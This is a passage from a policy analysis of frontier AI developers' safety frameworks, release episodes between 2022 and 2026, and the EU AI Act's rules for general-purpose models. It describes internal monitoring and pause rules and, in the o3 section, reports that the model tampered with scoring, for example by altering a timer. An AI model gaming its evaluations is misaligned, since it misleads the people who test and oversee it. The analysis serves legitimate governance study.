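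The wording of the ordinary deployment duty is also loose. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as setting stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, disagreed. It called the new structure more sensible than the old one but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance. The objection seems right about verification, since two evaluators could agree on how often a safeguard fails and still disagree about whether it sufficiently minimizes the risk.

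### Who can overrule the safety staff

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must review the test results and the planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones, but it cannot block a release. Management "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions".

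OpenAI must document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. For major deployments, the company must also publish its reasons for going ahead. If an executive rejected the group's advice, colleagues could find a record of it, but the public might not learn of the disagreement because OpenAI can summarize or redact what it publishes. Requiring management to publish any decision to reject the group's advice would come closer to a "comply or explain" rule.

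At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on the risk assessment and on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must both approve the report only if marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already pose, plays a "major role" in the company's argument for going ahead. Each can therefore veto the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use, but someone must first judge that marginal risk played that role.

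Anthropic must obtain outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust approves their selection. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

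OpenAI's August announcement sets a much stricter rule at a lower level. Detectors check each token, or fragment of text, that a model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".

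The rule covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as an earlier model, Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The company can probably accept such a strict default because each pause affects only one activity and is much less disruptive than withholding a finished model. OpenAI adopted the rule only after a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring had not been running on the unreleased model responsible because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

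### What Google DeepMind counts as acceptable

Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk are conditions for going ahead. If a model reaches a level at which criminals could misuse it, the risk "will be deemed" acceptable once the company judges that the deployment safeguards and security are good enough. For these models, the test of deployment safeguards applies only to external releases. For models that could automate AI research, it also applies to high-risk internal uses. It doesn't apply to further development in either case.

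Under Google DeepMind's framework, further development depends on security against theft of the model. The framework recommends a security level, but the company can also meet the condition by judging its security "adequate", for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This implies that a model that fails these tests should not go ahead, but the acceptance rules contain no equivalent of OpenAI's "halt". Google DeepMind also calls its assessments partly subjective and wants safeguards proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

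The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the April update an improvement overall. The update added the lower Tracked levels, which catch significant risks earlier, and raised the security standard for misuse risks. But the analysis found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

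Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment was mandatory in form and applied regardless of what competitors did.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the duty but changed how Anthropic would decide whether it applied. The first policy had prescribed tests and a sixfold buffer meant to ensure that the company tested well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. This resembles a rebuttable presumption, because the company has to show that the model is safe enough, but the company also judges whether it has succeeded. Anthropic turned one threshold,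 for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six.

Anthropic changed the policy because its prescribed methods went out of date and its three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. Anthropic (2026) lists several times the company fell short of the first policy. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and decided that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. A longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also shows that a company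 can extend its own deadline after missing it, which a firm that breaches a statute cannot do.

The two revisions of 2025 were smaller. In March, Anthropic added thresholds but dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), like Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still described the policy in its opening summary as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

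On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the safety policy that set the threshold with version 3.0, which it presented as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

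The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that specific lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

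Two duties to delay remain. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it "will delay" as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
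- If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

Neither duty covers the case that worried Anthropic, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. In that case, the company "would strongly consider pausing". In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. This power is entirely permissive, and any company has it without writing it down.

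Both duties also depend on a demanding condition. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally increase effective scale ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In version 3.4, released in July 2026, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI dramatically speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic explained that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, a threshold that "has proven difficult to operationalize".

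For chemical and biological weapons, where a dangerous capability may come much sooner, the company instead promises to keep specific protections at least as strong as its existing ones. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls on which users can bypass them. This commitment is firmer than a promise to consider pausing, and it doesn't depend on competitors.

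In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that the old text was clear about the conditions for a pause. If the commitment had always depended on other companies making equivalent ones, the critic said, Anthropic could have written that. The critic therefore called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be "a living document".

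Both are right about the text, but the critic has the stronger argument about what readers could reasonably expect. Most people would take a promise not to train a dangerous model without safeguards as a promise about that model, even if the company could revise its testing methods. Anthropic's concern about competitors is serious, and the case for a duty covering every developer rests on it too, but that concern was just as foreseeable in 2023. As in the flood plain example, the promise was easiest to make when the company was still far from having to keep it.

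### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's framework deals with careless competitors through an exit from the duty. If another developer releases or develops a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
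- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience its users without preventing much harm. The condition about overall risk is therefore easiest to meet after a rival has done the most damage. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst developer, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of whichever company is behaving worst. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective. If a third developer then released a similar model that stopped 30%, the clause could permit another reduction. OpenAI would have to show each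 time that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but it makes that assessment itself. The clause also sets no date for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves.

Rivals' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The three conditions do not expressly apply to that judgment. When Google DeepMind accepts a risk, it can likewise take into account that similarly capable public models have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk.

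OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's have different effects when a competitor's safeguards are unknown. Suppose a competitor announces a powerful model and publishes nothing about its safety. OpenAI cannot rigorously confirm that comparable safeguards are missing, so its full requirements still apply, while Anthropic lacks strong evidence that the competitor is safe, so its duty to match competitors does not begin. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Its argument about competition could justify a conditional duty to pause, but does not justify releasing the company from that duty because evidence is missing. Anthropic could have kept the old duty, with an exception for cases where it could show that pausing would make matters worse.

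### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in other safety-critical industries. Its 65 criteria covered identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in the twelve documents would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed much of the gap without new ideas. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

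The study also found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. An inspector can check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months much more easily than whether it "strongly considered" a pause, since almost any meeting on the subject would count as consideration. The scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a company with a vague framework could still behave cautiously.

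Some of those documents have changed. Anthropic has replaced its policy and amended the replacement four times, and Google DeepMind has issued version 3.1 of its framework. OpenAI has kept version 2 of its framework while preparing changes, but in May 2026 it added a separate document for legal requirements. The newer texts require more reporting and, at Anthropic, more outside review. Anthropic has moved further from the study's recommendations on thresholds for pausing.

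### Can a company bind itself?

A safety framework does not bind a company in the way a statute binds a regulator, because the company can release itself from the framework at any time. The framework can still be a real duty for most employees, who have no power to change it. An engineer at OpenAI cannot decide to skip the tests, and an Anthropic executive who wants to withhold a Risk Report must either persuade the board to change the policy or break it. The people who can amend the framework are bound only as long as they would rather keep it than explain why they changed it.

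Amendments can also remove a trigger. OpenAI's original framework had a Critical threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. Version 2 dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", arguing that the need for wider solutions does not excuse OpenAI from doing its own part.

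Publication makes such changes harder. Anthropic keeps old versions online and logs the differences, so critics could compare the 2026 text with the earlier promise. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Even with these measures, the board can approve a weaker policy.

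Anthropic also does not have to give advance notice of a change. It must publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it could announce a weaker rule and rely on it the same day. In 2026 its revisions have taken effect 27 to 43 days apart. At that pace, a developer could easily amend a rule between the start of a model's training and its release. Several of the 2026 revisions did make the policy stricter, however, including the one that let the trust request outside reviews.

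A notice period would help if it applied only to changes that weaken a commitment. A company could tighten its rules immediately but wait, say, 90 days before loosening them, and keep the old rules for any model already in training. Employees, customers and officials would then have time to object before the change affected a release. The company would lose some ability to correct a badly designed test, and it would need a narrow exception for a rule that turned out to be dangerous itself. A voluntary notice period would still have the same weakness as the rest of the policy unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

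California's law makes safety frameworks enforceable by requiring developers to follow the ones they publish, although each company still chooses most of what it promises. This requirement gives developers a reason to write vaguely, as the Supreme Court foresaw in *Norton*, and to keep their legal commitments in a separate document.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now address legal requirements in documents separate from their main safety frameworks. Anthropic has compliance frameworks for California's law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own process for approving changes, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework also includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Separate documents can make compliance clearer, but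 a regulator who wants to enforce the order to halt, or Anthropic's duty to delay, would first have to show that the law covers the document containing it.

Anthropic recommends "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties" and does not present its own policy as the best arrangement. The third parties would decide which companies must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate, so the company that wants to release a model would no longer make those decisions itself.

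## What AI companies did when safety testing met a release date

Outsiders know enough about seven AI releases since 2022 to say who could have delayed them and what those people did. In four, the developer or its partner skipped, rushed or postponed a safety step. In the other three, the developer added safeguards or restricted access.

| Release | Who could have delayed it | Safety step | Required or optional | Pressure |
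|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | A joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI | Review before release | Required under the companies' own process | Microsoft's plans for an AI search engine |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's executives, whom its board could reverse | Tests for catastrophic risks | Required under OpenAI's framework | A launch date that leaders had already set |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI's management | Testing by outside groups | Largely OpenAI's choice | Meta, Google and xAI |
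| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google | A public safety report | Promised, with no firm deadline | Rivals' frequent releases |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards | Required unless Anthropic could show that the model did not need them | Unfinished tests on a model ready for sale |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The same two people | Restricted access | Optional | Lost sales, and competition from OpenAI |
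| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's management | Safeguards for a Critical model | Required under OpenAI's framework | Competition from Anthropic |

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. In a 2023 description of its policies, Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 and wrote that the two companies had defined capability thresholds that "act as a trigger to review models" before their first release or downstream deployment. On paper, review was mandatory before any public use.

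*'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that a user in India had complained of disturbing replies from a Microsoft chatbot in November 2022, about three months before Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing search engine. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, offered an explanation in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted. He had heard that Microsoft tested a new Bing in India without the safety board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He said the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing's strange behavior and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

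His account was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Frank Shaw, a spokesperson, told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

Microsoft reversed its position in 2026 and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The confirmation followed a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned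 it.

Madhyamam is a regional outlet summarizing another publication's work, so it is weak evidence for the details of who knew what. But if it reports Microsoft's reversal correctly, the central fact is fairly secure, because a company has little reason to admit falsely to something it had denied for almost two years. Microsoft also had a motive to hurry. The Lokmat Times, carrying an agency summary of a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly with the new Bing, which competed with OpenAI's own ChatGPT.

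The episode suggests that a duty is not enough by itself. The companies had written a trigger and named a reviewer, but Microsoft could release the model to users without waiting for the reviewer's decision, and it seems to have faced no penalty. Microsoft's 2023 statement that it had "exercised this review process" on GPT-4 could be accurate about the later launch, but it would have given readers the wrong idea of what happened in India.

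### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, let executives decide whether a model was safe to deploy and let the board reverse their decisions, as ThePrint reported at the time. The first big chance to apply it was GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024 and announced the model on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

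Three people told The Washington Post anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet that date. According to the story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, the company had invited its staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

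A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the team had one week for testing. The team member acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" but said the week was long enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed for several weeks and lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

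This is the best-documented of the four unfavorable episodes because the two sides agree on what happened, though they disagree about whether a week was enough. OpenAI met its duty to test, but nobody had set a minimum time for the tests, so the launch date determined how long they could take. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results.

OpenAI did take a sensible precaution. In April, the safety team and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new version's tests found anything alarming. This would have let the team reject the new version without canceling the event.

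Testing also continued after the launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, attacked versions of the model from early March to late June. OpenAI could be criticized for releasing the model before outside testing was finished, but the later testing may have largely concerned some multimedia features that the company had held back from the public while safety work continued.

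### o3 and the "days" of testing

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes the report, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Decoder's summary also lists Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to keep up with. OpenAI released the new model, o3, on April 16.

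The cut looks less severe in the records of METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could pose catastrophic risks. METR received a version of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, one week before its release in February 2025. It worked on o3 and a smaller model over 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. METR therefore seems to have had longer with o3 than with GPT-4.5. But 15 days is a small fraction of six months, and the eight sources could still be right about other testers.

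In the time it had, METR found that o3 cheated to raise its score in roughly 1% of all its attempts at tasks. On one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer. METR did not think that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but warned that testing a model only after training provides limited assurance. A longer test might have found more, although METR's warning suggests that earlier access would help more than extra days at the end.

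The Financial Times's sources also objected to which models OpenAI had tested. Some tests used checkpoints, versions saved before training was complete, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company had also promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning models, or giving them extra training in a dangerous skill such as biology, to see how capable they could become. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

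No rule required OpenAI to give METR or anyone else a set number of days to test o3. OpenAI's internal review was mandatory, and its Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any category. The launch was the first under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published the day before. On April 24, eight days after the release, OpenAI added a section on the model's written reasoning to the system card.

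### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. About three weeks later, it published the model card, a short report on what a model can do and how the developer tested it. In 2023, Google and other developers had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. The promise was voluntary and set no deadline for publishing a report after a release.

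Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the model was an "experimental" release, that Google had already tested it for safety, and that the model card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published the card somewhat earlier, while the model was still in preview.

The dates are public, so readers don't have to rely on an anonymous source. They prove less than the leakers claim, because a company may have run tests without publishing a report. But within days of the release, Google had opened the "experimental" model to people using its app for free. If a duty begins at "general availability", a developer can decide when it begins by choosing the label. A drafter could avoid this by tying the duty to the number of people who can use the model.

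### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic could not finish a test of Claude Opus 4 in time for its release, so it assumed the worse result. Its policy then reserved a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, and so released it with the protections as a "precautionary and provisional" measure. The protections included classifiers that block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model.

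The policy's default largely determined the outcome here. Because Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under the invented clause, which requires a Director to find a grave risk first, the same uncertainty would have allowed Anthropic to release the model with ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic's precaution also had commercial advantages. Adding safeguards let the company release Opus 4 without waiting for a firm answer on whether the model required them, and Anthropic acknowledged that adopting the higher standard early would simplify releases. Only eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered the threat from sophisticated insiders. Critics of company frameworks would predict that a company would narrow a standard just before first having to meet it, but Anthropic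 also applied the standard before it was certain that it had to.

The source is Anthropic, so the company's motives are hard to check. But users could see that the classifiers existed, because the classifiers sometimes blocked them.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and chose not to release it to the general public. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations it had selected, according to The Slop's *OpenAI mocked Anthropic's velvet rope then built its own*. It wanted defenders to be able to fix important software before attackers could use a similar model.

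Neither of the two duties to delay in Anthropic's policy covers cybersecurity, so the policy allowed the company to sell the model widely. This is the clearest example among the seven cases of a developer using a purely permissive power against its immediate commercial interest.

On a podcast, Altman accused unnamed people of wanting to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group" and compared Anthropic's approach to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. The danger was more than advertising, although scarcity can be good marketing and a restricted launch needs less computing power. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. Three weeks after the podcast, The Slop reports, Altman announced that OpenAI would limit GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own security model, to a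 vetted group of defenders. The Slop is a minor, openly mocking site, but both of Altman's statements were public.

If this account is right, OpenAI adopted a similar restriction, so Anthropic's restraint did not simply give the market to a less careful rival, as the argument about competition would suggest. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have faced the same danger and made the same decision independently. Governments were also taking an interest by then. The Information reported in June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a release because of security concerns, and the same month a US order halted two later Anthropic models.

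Distributors can hold a model back too. In August 2025, Microsoft gave Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, a limited preview on its cloud service instead of a full launch because of safety concerns, according to *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025). Earlier that year, Microsoft had tested and deployed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in record time. Microsoft had the same discretion in both cases, and Grok's recent controversies probably made caution easier to justify.

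### Astra and the Critical threshold

Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires either safeguards during development or a halt. Tests of Astra in early August 2026 showed large gains in coding and hacking. OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and told the public the next day.

OpenAI then slowed development of the model and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It accepted this disruption before it was certain of the danger, but the steps fell short of a complete halt. OpenAI could argue that the framework did not yet require one, because "cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached".

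The stronger finding came on September 1, when OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. By then it had the new safeguards ready to announce. It never publicly said both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were missing, the combination that would most clearly have required a halt. The engineers may simply have worked fast, but the case also shows how much the timing of a finding matters when the company that makes it is also bound by it.

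Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes restrictions on Astra that included stricter isolation, monitoring and the encryption of saved copies of the model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that most customers could use the model for defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked them from building working attacks. A group of testers got the more advanced capabilities first, and vetted defenders were to get them later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

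The safeguards also inconvenienced legitimate users. OpenAI warned that they might mistake ordinary activity for misuse and interrupt long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For developers who connect their own software to the model, a flagged task stops. In ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may get a chance to review the flagged action. User review is a reasonable check on a model that exceeds its instructions, but probably a poor check on a user who gave it harmful ones.

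OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published an earlier date, so nobody outside the company knows how much of that time was delay. Decisions about risk continued after the release. On September 29 OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An always-on agent may create different risks from a chatbot, so a trigger that applies only when a model first goes on sale could miss an important change in how people use the model.

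On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which provided outside evidence about OpenAI's finding. The institute had built a simulated company network, hardened it, and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, each compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Sol, the earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

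The models had some advantages, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute still considers the result to support the Critical rating for both models, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have defended a lower one.

The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The tests support the finding that Astra is dangerous without protections, but they do not show whether the protections were good enough for a public release. The framework's duty depends on that second judgment, which OpenAI made itself. The results appeared 89 days after the launch. An outside body with the right to examine the model before launch could have given OpenAI's management the same evidence while it was still deciding whether to release it.

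### What leaks and announcements can prove

The public is more likely to hear about a dispute over a launch when safety researchers lose it, because losing gives them a reason to call a reporter. When they win, the public sees only a product that arrives somewhat later than it might have. With GPT-4o, outsiders would not have seen even a delay, because OpenAI's fallback plan was to launch the older version on the planned day if the tests alarmed the team.

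Confidentiality, however, hides failures. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million in equity. Colleagues with the same complaints may well have signed. OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's equity and would drop such clauses. But broader confidentiality agreements still limited what employees could reveal, according to an open letter that Kokotajlo helped organize. Companies can also publicize their caution when it suits them.

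An example with invented numbers shows how far this could distort the record. Suppose a delay was warranted 40 times, and safety staff obtained it 30 times and failed 10 times, a failure rate of 25%. If half the failures leak and only one in ten delays becomes known, the public hears of five failures and three delays, an apparent failure rate of about 63%, and will think that safety staff usually lose. If companies instead announce half of their delays and confidentiality agreements keep four-fifths of the failures secret, the public hears of two failures and 15 delays, an apparent failure rate of about 12%, even though safety staff obtained the same number of delays in both cases.

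Nobody has counted how often a delay was warranted. That would require judging how dangerous each model looked before release, and the people with the best evidence disagree about that. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-4o does not show whether a week of testing was enough, because a carelessly tested model can still turn out to be harmless.

Single episodes can still disprove sweeping claims. Mythos Preview shows that a developer with competitors may use a discretionary power to hold a model back. The Indian test, if the later reports are right, shows that companies do not always carry out reviews that their own processes require. Legislators cannot infer from either episode how often to expect such behavior.

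The episodes are also a poor basis for comparing "may" with "shall". Companies choose which steps to make compulsory, and may well choose the ones they expect to be easy. OpenAI's compulsory step for GPT-4o was to run tests that its staff expected the model to pass, whereas Anthropic's optional step for Mythos Preview was to give up most of its potential customers. If companies complied more often with the compulsory steps, that might be because those steps were easier.

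Some of the missing records probably exist, for example in the files of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A law could require each developer to tell a regulator, in confidence, whenever its safety staff recommended a delay, including how long they asked for and what management did. Those reports would still leave out delays that staff wanted but thought it pointless to request.

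## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable AI models to test them, report serious incidents and answer questions from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission, which acts through a department called the AI Office, can respond by examining a model, asking for safeguards, fining the developer or having the model withdrawn, but the Act rarely obliges it to do any of these things. The Commission's powers over these developers began on August 2, 2026.

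The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can do many kinds of task. A system, such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applicants, is a product that runs on a model. The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most systems and have a firmer duty to investigate than the Commission does.

### From the computation threshold to a fine

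In the Act's rules for general-purpose models, nearly every "shall" applies to the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", and nearly every "may" applies to the Commission.

| Step | Article | Who acts | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk | 52 | Developer | Shall |
| Reject an unproven claim that such a model poses no systemic risk | 52 | Commission | Shall |
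| Designate other models as posing systemic risk | 52 | Commission | May |
| Document the model and publish a summary of its training data | 53 | Developer | Shall |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | 54 | Developer | Shall |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | 55 | Developer | Shall |
| Ask the Commission to use its powers | 88 | National authority | May |
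| Complain about a model's developer | 89 | Company that builds on the model | May |
| Send the AI Office a formal alert | 90 | Scientific panel | May |
| Use its powers after an alert | 90 | Commission | May |
| Request information | 91 | Commission | May |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | Commission | May |
| Request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Commission | May |
| Impose a fine | 101 | Commission | May |

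The duties in Article 55 apply only to models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm through, for example, biological weapons or loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, explains that the law presumes a model to have the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. A developer that has planned a large enough training run may therefore have to give notice before the run ends.

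The model's status is a rebuttable presumption, so the developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the argument unsubstantiated, it "shall reject" the argument and the model keeps its status. The Commission has more discretion if the developer never gives notice. It "may decide to designate" the model, though the developer would have broken its duty to notify and could be fined.

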